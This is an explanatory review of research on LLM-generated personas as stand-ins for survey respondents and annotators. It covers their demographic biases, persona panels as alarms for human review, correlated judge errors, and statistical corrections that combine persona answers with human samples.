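Researchers often want more detail than a census provides, so they ask a model to fill in each persona's job, politics and hobbies. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can skew the results before researchers ask the personas any questions.

The researchers used six open models to build about a million personas at four levels of detail. The simplest personas had only traits such as age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. At the second level, a model added facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists. At the third, it also described the person's politics and leisure interests in its own words. At the most detailed level, it wrote a free description of the whole person.

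The researchers then had the personas vote in past presidential elections. With Llama 3.1 70B, the census-only personas came closest to the real 2024 result. As the model wrote more of each persona, the vote moved further left, until the Democratic candidate won every state. Votes in the 2016 and 2020 elections also drifted left, although the training text probably included those results. The drift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another answered for them.

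Silicon sampling takes its mix of people from a survey. If a model writes the personas, the model also helps determine the mix. In a state split evenly between two parties whose members vote for their own side 90% of the time, Democrats get 50% of the vote. If the model makes 75% of the personas Democrats, their simulated share of the vote is 70%, even if the model predicts each party's voting rates exactly.

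The drift also appeared outside elections. Personas with more model-written detail were more likely to choose an expensive eco-friendly car over a cheaper conventional one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li, Chen and colleagues had no human answers to those questions, so these results show only that the personas' answers changed. The descriptions also became more positive in tone as the model wrote more.

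Defenders can reply that richer personas helped in the study by Park and colleagues, but the extra detail there came from interviews with real people, whereas here a model invented it. Invented backstories fall somewhere in between, because researchers can match their narrators to survey respondents on age or party but not on every trait the model made up.

### Party as a shortcut

Even when every persona copies a real person's profile, a model can rely too much on one part of that profile. In a January 2026 draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin gave about 30 models the profiles of more than 17,000 Americans and had the models answer 30 policy questions from a 2021 survey. Claude 3 Haiku, a small 2024 model, was among the most accurate. It got 72% of individual answers right and made about a third fewer errors than always guessing the majority view would.

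Shor and colleagues then measured how much each trait in a profile influenced the answers of both real and simulated respondents. The models relied heavily on party and used other traits much less accurately. Nearly all the models also placed the two parties further apart than they really are. Every model was less accurate about Republicans than about Democrats. GPT-5 mini's estimates of the share supporting a policy were typically off by 11 percentage points for Democrats and 19 for Republicans.

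The draft also concludes that models do badly on rare groups such as Black Republicans, but its evidence is mixed and comes only from GPT-3.5. The model's average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans (27 points) than for White Republicans (29 points), but it identified the majority side on only half of the issues for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for White Republicans. The survey included 121 Black Republicans, so its figures for them are uncertain by several points.

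Most of the newer commercial models in the draft are small, cheap versions, so its results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But the demographic personas in the study by Park and colleagues ran on Claude Opus 5.5, and they also overstated how closely people's opinions follow their ideology.

### Correcting a known bias

A biased estimate can still be useful if the bias is known. If personas always doubled the gap between Democrats and Republicans, for example, researchers could correct a simulated gap of 40 points to 20. But they would first have to measure the bias against real people's answers, and the correction would work only if the bias stayed the same on new questions.

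Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, found that even the direction of the bias can depend on how researchers build the personas. They simulated people from up to six countries with four open models and scored how much answers differed between countries, where 100% matches the human data. Personas given only a country scored between 184% and 501%, while those with detailed personalities, beliefs and lifestyles scored between 14% and 59%. The score magnifies differences, so making the real differences between countries 50% larger would raise it to about 240%. Still, a correction that worked for the first kind of persona would make the second kind worse.

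The researchers drew the detailed personas' traits from the same lists for every country, so simulated Germans and Kenyans had the same mix of beliefs, which may account for much of the flattening. Yet these personas usually came closest to each country's own answers. A team that checked accuracy one country at a time would probably have chosen the personas that most reduced the differences between countries.

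Small changes to a prompt can also shift the bias. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 people in 100 different orders. Simulated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. A team could limit this variation by keeping the order fixed, but it would have to measure the bias again whenever it changed the prompt or the model.

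Flattening is harder to correct than a shifted average or an exaggerated gap. If 100 personas give the same answer, rescaling their answers will not recover the missing views.

### Where critics expect personas to fail

If the critics are right, demographic personas will keep erring toward what outsiders believe about a group, even with better models. They will exaggerate differences on traits with strong stereotypes, such as political party, and show too little variety among people who share a label. Adding detail from real people should reduce these errors, but invented detail will not fix them. Wang and colleagues would still object to some uses of an accurate persona, because it would replace people who could speak for themselves.

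The critics' case would be much weaker if demographic personas, built without interviewing anyone, reproduced the disagreements within large groups such as Republicans or women.

The critics have less reason to expect failure when personas rate specific items on which real groups barely differ, so accurate average ratings on those items would not refute the critics' argument. Items on which groups differ, or on which members of the same group disagree, would test it better.

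## The case for treating persona disagreement only as an alarm

Some researchers accept that personas may misrepresent groups but still want to use them in oversight. They argue that a panel of personas doesn't have to resemble the public to show which outputs a person should check. Suppose a model removes a comment when its prompt stresses harm but keeps it when the prompt stresses free expression. Whoever wrote the prompt has decided the case, perhaps without knowing it, and that may be reason enough for a person to review it.

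Researchers who take this view, including Wawer and Chudziak, mostly use perspective personas. A free-expression persona, for example, isn't meant to sound like women or Republicans, so much of the critics' case doesn't apply to it.

Sensitivity to the prompt isn't enough to justify using disagreement as an alarm, though. A developer could build a panel with one persona that removes everything and another that keeps everything, and the two would disagree about every comment. An alarm is useful only if the panel disagrees most about the outputs that most need a person's judgment.

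### Why ranking matters more than likeness

Suppose two groups of people judge three chatbot replies. The table shows invented gaps between the groups' objection rates, in percentage points, and the gaps that two persona panels produce. A minus sign means the panel has the wrong group objecting more.

| Reply | Gap between people | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 10 | −20 |
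| C | 40 | 20 | 5 |

Panel 1 halves every gap, but a team with time to review only one reply would still choose C. A team that wants to review every reply with a human gap of at least 15 points can set the panel's threshold at 7.5, which selects B and C. Even if the shrinkage isn't proportional, the ranking stays the same as long as a larger gap between people always produces a larger gap between personas.

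Panel 2 overstates the disagreement about A by 20 points, reverses the gap on B and misses nearly all of the gap on C. The team would now review A first and C last, and any threshold low enough to flag C would also flag A and B. The reversal on B does no harm by itself, because a gap of −20 is as large as a gap of 20 and the reviewer still gets the reply.

An alarm can therefore work despite severe distortion, but only if the distortion is uniform across items. The exaggerated party differences that Shor and colleagues found would do little damage if all the replies were about party politics and the exaggeration was similar throughout. In a mix of political and medical replies, the same exaggeration would push the political ones up the list, and reviewers might never reach a medical reply that divides people more.

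### Setting the threshold with a human sample

A team needs some human judgments to rescale a threshold. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) worked out how to do this for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. They prompt a model five times, each time with five example choices from a different annotator, and average the probabilities it gives each text. When these simulated annotators disagree, the average moves toward 50% and the model's confidence score falls.

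The researchers then take a sample of comparisons that people have already judged. Starting with the strictest threshold, they count how often the model disagreed with the human majority in the cases that passed, and add a margin for chance. They keep lowering the threshold as long as the error rate plus the margin stays within a chosen limit. For example, 4 errors in 100 cases are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%, so a team with a 10% limit could try a lower threshold.

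Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries, with a 10% limit and 500 human-judged comparisons. Cheaper models passed uncertain cases to stronger ones. Together, the models judged 55.7% of the cases, left the rest undecided, and met the limit in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. The researchers also tested GPT-4 alone, with a 90% confidence threshold that they did not adjust to human choices. It judged 89.6% of the cases but met the limit in only 42% of trials.

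If a confidence score ranks cases badly, the procedure stops lowering the threshold sooner and leaves more cases undecided. As long as new cases resemble the human sample, uneven distortion then creates extra work for a team rather than hidden mistakes.

Likeness to real people also mattered little. Jung and colleagues measured how often a case in which GPT-4 agreed with the human majority had a higher confidence score than a case in which it disagreed. On comparisons of chatbot answers, the figure was 0.642 with the model's ordinary probabilities and 0.723 with simulated annotators, where 0.5 is chance. When they replaced the annotators' example choices with random ones, the figure was still 0.705, so most of the gain didn't depend on imitating particular people. However, this test concerns whether a model agrees with the majority, and a model can be wrong about a question on which people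 all agree.

### From kinds of disagreement to actions

A team also needs rules for what to do when personas disagree. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) proposes rules that depend on the personas' reasons as well as their verdicts. Five perspective personas each judge a comment and explain their verdict. A program then checks whether enough of them reached the same verdict and whether their explanations are similar in meaning.

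| | Same verdict | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Similar reasons | Accept the verdict | Escalate to a person |
| Different reasons | Accept the verdict and keep the different explanations | Seek more context or hold another round of discussion |

The right-hand column is based on the idea that personas who disagree but give similar reasons have probably understood the comment in the same way and weighed the same considerations differently. More information is unlikely to settle that disagreement, so a person should decide. If their reasons differ, they may have read the comment differently, and more context could help.

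The comment about "these people" falls under escalation, because the personas cited the same reference to a group, degrading language and political context but reached different verdicts. Missing context may still have caused the disagreement. Wawer and Chudziak accept that the written reasons can't settle whether it did, partly because a model may write reasons to fit a verdict it has already reached.

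All four rules are defaults. A comment that is high-risk or raises a legal issue goes to a person even if every persona agrees. If the risk is low and review is expensive, the system can accept the majority verdict despite a split.

Considering the personas' reasons as well as their verdicts reduces the number of escalations. In a trial on 600 comments, chosen to cover different levels of human disagreement, the personas disagreed about 458, so escalating every disagreement would send 76% of the comments to reviewers. Escalating only the comments where personas gave different verdicts but similar reasons would send 76 comments, or 13%.

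The remaining 382 comments would need more context or discussion, and the rules don't cover cases where neither is enough. Human annotators disagreed about these comments almost as much as about the 76, so a team that never sent them to a person would miss many disputes.

### An alarm that responds to concern

A panel can also raise an alarm when any of its members is worried, whether or not the others disagree. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The "10th Juror"*, built a panel of this kind to find biased sentences in Dutch government documents. It works in five steps:

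1. The system retrieves relevant law, policy and writing guidance, and a model summarizes it without giving a verdict.
2. A "scout" model lists the social groups that the sentence may affect.
3. Nine "jurors" check the sentence for bias on subjects such as disability, migration, religion and welfare. If the scout has listed a group that no juror covers, the system creates a tenth juror for it.
4. A set of fixed rules decides whether to clear the sentence or escalate it.
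5. A "judge" model decides the escalated cases. If it finds bias, another model rewrites the sentence, and the system checks the new version.

Three kinds of alert trigger escalation. A hard alert fires when the scout's confidence passes a set level, with a separate level for groups on a watchlist. A soft alert fires when several jurors report weaker but consistent signs of bias. A fail-safe alert fires when a juror's answer is missing or unreadable, so that a technical fault can't be mistaken for approval.

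One example sentence calls for stricter home visits to single mothers with a migrant background in one neighborhood to combat benefit fraud. The jurors for migration, gender, class and welfare all objected. The judge model labeled the sentence biased, and the rewrite replaced the targeted group with objective signs of risk. An alarm based on disagreement would not have gone off if all nine jurors had objected, because there would have been no disagreement among them.

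Miao and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with expert labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses biased sentences or wrongly flags neutral ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, the panel scored 0.880, while the same model with a simple prompt scored 0.664. One long prompt that supplied the same legal evidence and asked for all the steps at once scored 0.812, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not require separate jurors. The panel's clearest advantage was that it flagged only 2.5% of neutral sentences, compared with 6.7% for the long prompt and 15.2% for the simple one.

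The alert rules cleared 64.8% of sentences before they reached the judge. When the researchers sent every sentence to the judge instead, accuracy did not change, but the cost rose from $7.35 to $18.30 per 1,000 sentences. The alerts therefore lost no cases that the judge would have caught, but they may have missed some that a person would have caught, since the complete system missed about 10% of the sentences that experts had labelled biased.

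Miao and colleagues say people must review the results in any real use, but their experiments sent escalated sentences to a model acting as a judge. If human reviewers replaced the judge, they would have to read about 350 of every 1,000 sentences. The reported error rates imply that the judge found bias in fewer than half of those.

A fixed panel may lack a perspective that matters, so the tenth juror, the scout, can add a juror to supply it. Miao and colleagues tested this by removing each of the other nine jurors in turn and running the panel on sentences from the missing category. The average F1 was 0.807 without the scout and 0.875 when the scout could create a replacement. But disability, religion and the other missing categories are familiar subjects, so the test doesn't show that a model would detect the absence of an unfamiliar group.

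### Jurors trained on real people's ratings

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced simulated jurors designed to resemble real people. The system used a dataset in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments, with five ratings per comment. It learns from the text of each comment and from each annotator's group memberships and past ratings, then predicts how that annotator would rate a new comment.

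A moderator describes each member of a twelve-person jury, such as a Black woman or a conservative man. The system picks matching annotators at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries and uses the median result, which limits the effect of an unusual jury.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 on average. A standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for every annotator, was off by 0.90. A version given the annotators' groups but not their individual ratings was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 with the standard classifier to 0.65.

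Unlike a perspective panel, these jurors can each be checked against a real person's ratings, and they let moderators see who is likely to object and choose whose views should count. When 16 moderators designed juries for an imaginary platform, their juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's 13.6% of the time on average. Gordon and colleagues used the juries to make decisions, not to call in a reviewer, and juries must resemble real people more closely to make decisions than to raise an alarm.

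The main drawback of Gordon and colleagues' jury model is the data it requires. They used more than half a million ratings, along with personal details about the people who gave them, and still had to drop about 4% of the seats that moderators requested because too few annotators fitted the description. A perspective panel needs only a few prompts, which a team can rewrite for a new subject. Gordon and colleagues also warn that details such as sexual orientation could leak, that the model could misrepresent minorities, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility.

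Gordon and colleagues considered using a single persona for each group and rejected the idea because it hides disagreement within the group. Perspective personas don't represent groups, so they avoid this problem, but they also can't show a moderator which people an output would offend.

### When the panel raises no alarm

Personas built on one model share its gaps in knowledge. If the model fails to recognize a coded insult, the harm persona will report no harm, the legal persona will report no legal offense, and the free-expression persona will classify the insult as ordinary speech. Under Wawer and Chudziak's rules, the system would accept this verdict and might treat the different reasons as evidence for it.

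Tests on factual questions show how persistent shared errors can be. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a text supported a claim. One played a skeptic, one an advocate and one a subject expert. Ji then tried several rewritten versions of their prompts on 120 new cases, and the panel got 49 of the cases wrong under every version.

Changing the persona also does little to make one model's errors independent. In *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), the errors of two copies of Qwen 2.5 32B had a correlation of 0.690 when the copies shared a persona and 0.648 when they had different personas. Changing the model helps more. On mathematics and science questions, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different families.

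A standard formula shows what such correlations mean for a panel. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

Effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Five judges have an effective number of 1.4 if their correlation is 0.648, and 1.7 if it is 0.47. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models, from seven families, that judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their effective number was 2.2.

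Better prompts may help a little. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.388 among personas with more concretely described perspectives, compared with 0.461 among lay personas. All these figures come from tasks with an accepted answer. Personas diverge more easily when their prompts tell them to put different values first, as the 458 splits in 600 comments show, but different values can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

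An organization would also be mistaken to assume that the public agrees whenever the panel does. Disagreement among Kohli's nine models was a useful warning, because their majority verdict differed from that of 100 human annotators on 36.9% of the questions where the models split. But the models' agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared. When they were unanimous, their verdict still differed from the annotators' 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

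Even a good alarm can miss many disputed replies. Suppose people would dispute 100 of 1,000 replies, and a panel flags 50, including 40 of the disputed ones. A flagged reply is then eight times as likely to be disputed as one chosen at random, but a company that described the other 950 as acceptable to the public would be wrong about 60 of them. Reviewers could estimate how many disputed replies the alarm misses by also checking 100 of the unflagged replies at random, where they would find about six.

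Defenders reply that a persona panel doesn't have to be the only alarm. Wawer and Chudziak's rules already send high-risk and legally sensitive comments to people regardless of how the personas vote. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes another alarm for content moderation, a separately trained model that estimates how likely an automated decision is to be wrong. It accounts for practical limits when sending cases to reviewers. User complaints and random checks can also catch cases on which every persona agrees.

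A second alarm adds more when it catches cases the first one misses. Suppose a persona panel catches 60% of disputed replies and user complaints catch 50%. If their misses are unrelated, the two together catch 80%, because only 40% × 50% = 20% of disputed replies escape both. If complaints catch only replies that the panel has already flagged, the total stays at 60%. A second panel built on the same model is likely to miss many of the same replies as the first, so the other alarms should rely on different models or, better, on people.

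## The case for personas corrected by human answers

Some researchers propose collecting persona answers to every item, which is cheap, and human answers to a random sample of the same items. They would use the sample to estimate how wrong the personas are on average, then correct for that error. This keeps people in the process while using personas for more than flagging possible problems. Supporters can accept most of the critics' evidence because they already expect personas to be wrong.

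*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with the common practice of checking that a model matches people on some questions and then trusting it on others. That practice can fail even when the model's errors are small, because the errors may differ between groups. Suppose a model's predictions of donations are $2 too high for supporters of one party and $2 too low for supporters of another. The errors cancel in the overall average, but if the first party's supporters actually give $5 more, the simulated gap is $9. The paper cites a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet an estimate based on its labels had a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

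### Measuring the error and removing it

The standard way to make the correction is prediction-powered inference (PPI). Researchers average the persona answers over all items, then add the average difference between human and persona answers on the items that people also rated:

Estimate = average persona answer on all items + average of (human answer − persona answer) on the rated items

For example, a team may want to know what share of 10,000 chatbot replies people would call harmful. The personas call 30% of them harmful. In a random sample of 500, people call 42% harmful and the personas call 31% harmful. Adding this 11-point difference to the personas' 30% gives an estimate of 41%. The human ratings alone would have given 42%. The corrected estimate is lower because the personas called 31% of the sample harmful but only 30% of the full set, which suggests that the sample contained a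 slightly higher share of harmful replies.

The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the personas predict human answers poorly. Let F be the personas' average over all 10,000 replies, and M the average that people would give. In a random sample, the expected difference between human and persona answers is M − F. Adding this difference to F gives an expected estimate of F + (M − F) = M, whatever F is.

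This cancellation requires a random human sample. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) points out that crowdworkers may opt out of rating very sensitive content. If personas judge mild replies well but miss much of the harm in disturbing ones, a sample of mostly mild replies will make the personas' error look too small. A similar problem arises when the raters differ from the people whose views the team wants.

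Guerdan and colleagues' remedy combines two models. One predicts human ratings from the persona's rating, the text and the rater's characteristics. The other estimates which kinds of raters and texts the sample underrepresents, so that their ratings can count for more. The final estimate is valid if either model is good enough. However, neither model can correct for unrecorded differences between the raters and the wider public.

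The same method can estimate the variance of people's ratings, which measures how much they disagree overall. But it corrects only aggregate figures, not individual verdicts. The team in the example would learn that people find about 41% of the replies harmful, but not which ones, so the correction would not improve an alarm.

### How many human answers the personas save

The saving depends on how strongly persona and human answers correlate, as *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) notes. Let n be the number of human answers, S their standard deviation, T the standard deviation of the persona answers, and r the correlation between the two. Researchers can multiply every persona answer by a weight w, which is 1 in the basic version above. If there are so many persona answers that their overall average is practically exact, then

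Variance of the estimate = (S² − 2wrST + w²T²) / n

The variance is smallest when w = rS/T, which gives

Variance of the estimate = S²(1 − r²) / n

Human answers alone would give S²/n. With the best weight, the human sample is therefore worth 1/(1 − r²) times its size.

| Correlation (r) | Worth of each human answer | Human answers needed to match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 960 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 750 |
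| 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 |

The weight w matters when persona answers correlate weakly with human answers. If the two vary equally and w stays at 1, the variance of the estimate is 2(1 − r)S²/n, where r is their correlation. When r is 0.2, that is 1.6 times the variance from human answers alone, so the team would have done better without the personas.

A constant error doesn't make personas less useful, since personas that rate every reply one point too harshly can still have a correlation of 1 with human ratings. But if personas give every reply the same rating, they don't reduce the number of human answers needed, even if that rating is the correct average.

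High correlations are hard to reach on disputed outputs because people give different answers to the same item. In the harm ratings that Li and colleagues collected, features of the request explained 27% of the variance. A prediction that explained exactly that much would have a correlation of 0.52 with the ratings, and would make each human answer as informative as 1.37 answers without the prediction. Averaging several people's ratings of each item would raise the correlation, but each item would then need several ratings. Most measured correlations for digital twins are closer to 0.2 than to 0.9.

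Hullman and colleagues also warn that the gains may be modest when human behavior varies a lot. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometrics paper, concludes that simulated subjects can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it.

### Directing human raters to the groups a model gets wrong

Applying the same correction to every group can make the estimate for a small group worse. Suppose personas overstate objections by 10 points in a group that makes up 80% of the public, and understate them by 20 points in the other 20%. Overall, they overstate objections by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. Subtracting 4 points from both groups corrects the public average but leaves the small group's estimate 24 points too low instead of 20.

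A team that cares about each group needs a separate correction for each, and a random sample may include few people from the smaller ones. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, designed a method for this problem:

1. A language model rates every text.
2. Researchers collect a first set of human ratings at random.
3. A simpler model learns from those ratings to predict the language model's error from a rater's demographics.
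4. Researchers collect more ratings in batches, favoring groups with a high predicted error, and update the predictions after each batch.
5. When they calculate each group's average, they give less weight to ratings that were more likely to enter the sample, so that the uneven sampling doesn't bias the result.

They tested the method on ratings of how polite emails were and how offensive Reddit comments were. Each task had 1,000 human ratings, and the method could use 200 of them. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, over 20 trials with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. "All ages" is the average of three age groups.

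| Method | Politeness, all ages | Politeness, 50 and over | Offensiveness, all ages | Offensiveness, 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts alone | 7.0 | 12.9 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Correction with a random human sample | 6.4 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Correction with a targeted human sample | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Persona prompting was least accurate for people aged 50 and over, but on offensiveness it failed for every age group. For people aged 35 to 49, the confidence interval missed the human average in all 20 trials. Personas also made some models less accurate. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the error on offensiveness was 28.9 points with a plain prompt, 48.4 with personas, and 5.3 with a few example ratings instead of personas.

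On offensiveness, the correction mattered much more than targeting. Targeting raised the average number of ratings from people aged 50 and over from 21.6 to 25.8 and cut the error for that group by 0.4 points, but the error for people under 35 rose from 2.4 to 7.3. Targeting did better on politeness, where three extra ratings from the oldest group cut its error by 2.4 points, though the errors for both younger groups rose by more than 2 points.

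Mehrotra and colleagues measured accuracy with a fixed number of human ratings, so they didn't measure how many ratings the method saves. None of their comparisons uses the 200 human ratings alone, so the results don't show how much the language model contributed.

Targeting can help only if the model's error differs between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues found no reliable difference for irony ratings or for the Brexit-tweet hate-speech labels that Sarumi and colleagues also used, so Mehrotra's group expected no benefit from targeting in either case. A team can check for such differences with its first set of human ratings.

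### The groups that benefit least

Critics can object that personas save the fewest human answers for the groups they portray worst, and the savings formula supports this objection. If the correlation between persona and human answers is 0.8 for a large group and 0.2 for a small one, a team that wants the precision of 400 human ratings for each needs 144 people from the large group and 384 from the small one. Nearly all the savings come from the group that was easier to study.

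Supporters can reply that the team can collect the ratings it saved from the small group instead. If it still collects 800 human ratings, 218 from the large group and 582 from the small one, each group's estimate becomes as precise as about 606 human ratings alone would make it. The small group's estimate improves even though the personas provide little information about that group.

This reply works only if more members of the small group are available and willing to take part. If each costs three times as much to recruit, the 256 ratings saved in the large group pay for only 85 more in the small one. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that the extra work falls on groups that are often already marginalized, and argue that participants' pay should reflect it. Personas do not make poorly modeled groups cheap to consult, so the objection is correct on that point. It doesn't count against the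 correction itself, because with a good weight and a reasonably large sample, poor personas leave a group's estimate about as precise as human answers alone would.

### Mixing simulated and human labels in training

Developers who train a model need a label for each item, which PPI doesn't provide. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested whether persona ratings could supplement human ones. They trained a model to predict how a particular annotator would rate a text. Their model, a "mixture of experts", contains several smaller networks and sends each case to only two or three of them, chosen partly by the annotator's demographics. Different networks can therefore learn how different groups judge.

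Before using any persona ratings for training, Xu and colleagues compared them with individual people's ratings. The table gives the average error for Llama 3.3 70B, the most accurate of four models overall, and for a baseline that always guesses the dataset's average rating. Safety ratings used a three-point scale, and the others used a five-point scale.

| Task | Persona ratings | Always guessing the average |
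|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Offensiveness | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Politeness | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 1.02 | 0.87 |

Xu and colleagues then varied how many persona ratings they added and which personas supplied them. They also tried three ways of using the ratings:

- training on persona ratings first and human ratings afterwards
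- mixing the two and treating them equally
- mixing them but giving more weight to persona ratings that were closer to human ones, or that came from rarer groups

No combination helped on every task. Adding persona ratings reduced errors most on offensiveness and safety, made little difference on politeness, and did not help with doctors' communication. Personas chosen at random helped more than a set selected to represent different kinds of annotators.

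Xu and colleagues suggest that simulated labels help most where annotators disagree and judgments are less personal. The table offers a simpler explanation. The labels helped on the two tasks where personas beat the constant guess and did little or nothing on the two where personas lost to it. This comparison leaves out toxicity, for which Xu and colleagues describe no effect of mixing. Under either explanation, mixing labels lacks PPI's guarantee because no step removes the personas' average error. Xu and colleagues advise against ever substituting simulated ratings for those of real, diverse people.

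### Testing whether a model can take an annotator's place

A team may prefer to use a small human sample once, to decide whether a model can do an annotator's job. Researchers have proposed three statistical tests for this:

- The Alternative Annotator Test leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that annotator did. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.
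- The Statistical Turing Test puts the model in each annotator's place and checks that the panel's agreement neither falls nor rises by more than a set margin.
- The AltRA-Test replaces one human rating per item with the model's and checks only that agreement doesn't fall too far.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced the last of these for datasets in which different people rate different items. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's rating and recalculates agreement. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by 10%. On the DICES safety conversations, human agreement was 0.20, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Disagreement could therefore rise from 0.80 to 0.88, which would lower agreement to 0.12. A model must stay within that limit after an allowance for chance.

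Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, without personas, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough to tell whether a model passed.

Passing the test shows that a model preserves the judgments annotators share, but not that it represents all of them. Omar and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating two groups of annotators, each with its own correct answer for every item. The splits ranged from nine annotators and one to five and five. A model that followed the larger group and ignored the smaller one usually passed, sometimes even when it made more random errors than the people did. When the larger group dominated, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even when it made fewer errors than the people.

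This happens because the test compares the model with whoever else is on the panel. If nine annotators belong to one group and one belongs to another, two annotators drawn at random will both come from the larger group 80% of the time. A model that matches the smaller group's answers will then usually differ from both. A developer who used the test to choose a replacement for a varied panel could reject the only model that represented a minority.

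Testing each group separately addresses this problem. On the DICES conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all 123 annotators, but only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latino annotators.

A model can pass the test within a group and still erase the disagreement inside it, because always giving the group's most typical answer raises agreement. Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version of the test that also fails models for raising agreement too much. With the default margin, the stricter version cut the share of simulated models that passed despite being more accurate than the human annotators from 98% to 3%.

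### Checking personas before paying for people

A team can catch some bad personas before it collects many human answers. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks and tests them on nine models. The models rated 160 claims that a fact-checker might review, using a six-point scale for how much each claim could harm particular groups.

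One check is whether the simulated ratings are logically consistent. If simulated men give a claim an average rating of 2 and simulated women give it 4, the simulated average person can't give it 5. On four divisive topics, only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt put the average person's rating between the men's and women's ratings on at least 80% of claims. The check is harsh when simulated men and women almost agree, because a small random difference can then put the average person's rating outside the range.

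The other check compares simulated gaps with the gaps experts expect. Men and women should agree on obvious claims such as "A circle is round" but differ on claims about abortion. One version of GPT-3.5 produced a gap of 0.45 points on the obvious claims. GPT-4 produced no gap on those, but its gap on abortion was only 0.07 points. None of the nine models met both expectations.

Neumann and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 on average human ratings of 40 claims. The training improved its results on the check about gaps, where it met every expectation, but lowered its score on the basic consistency check from 44% to 19%.

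Failing these checks would not bias a PPI estimate, but it would be a reason to doubt that the personas will save many human answers. A pilot with human raters is a more direct way to estimate the saving. If 100 randomly chosen human answers have a correlation of 0.5 with the persona answers, the true correlation probably lies between about 0.35 and 0.65. Each further human answer would then be worth between 1.1 and 1.7 human answers used without personas, and the team could compare that saving with the cost of running the personas.

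## Do personas get the differences between groups right?

In the widest-ranging recent test, personas predicted real groups' answers less accurately than a method that ignores group differences and uses the survey's average answer for every group. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, gave three leading models questions from ten surveys of the United States and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The personas represented groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

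Personas can do worse than that baseline because they are wrong about how groups differ or about the public as a whole. Suppose a policy has 40%, 50% and 60% support in three equally large groups. The table compares two invented persona panels with the baseline, in percentage points.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average error | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 50 | 60 | | 20 |
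| Survey average for every group | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Panel 1 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 15 | 20 |
| Panel 2 | 52 | 50 | 48 | 8 | −4 |

Panel 1 gets every gap between groups right but overstates support by 15 points in each group, so the survey average is a much more accurate estimate of each group's support. A small human sample would be enough to correct this error. Panel 2 has about half the error of panel 1, but it puts the groups in the wrong order, which no single correction applied to all groups could fix.

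Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differ most. An error that is the same for every group can't cause that, so this result is stronger evidence against personas than losing to the survey average. The models made groups too alike on some topics and too different on others. For example, they erased differences in people's access to services but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. Models sometimes distorted the same groups in different ways on the same question. They were also less accurate about people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and about racial and ethnic minorities.

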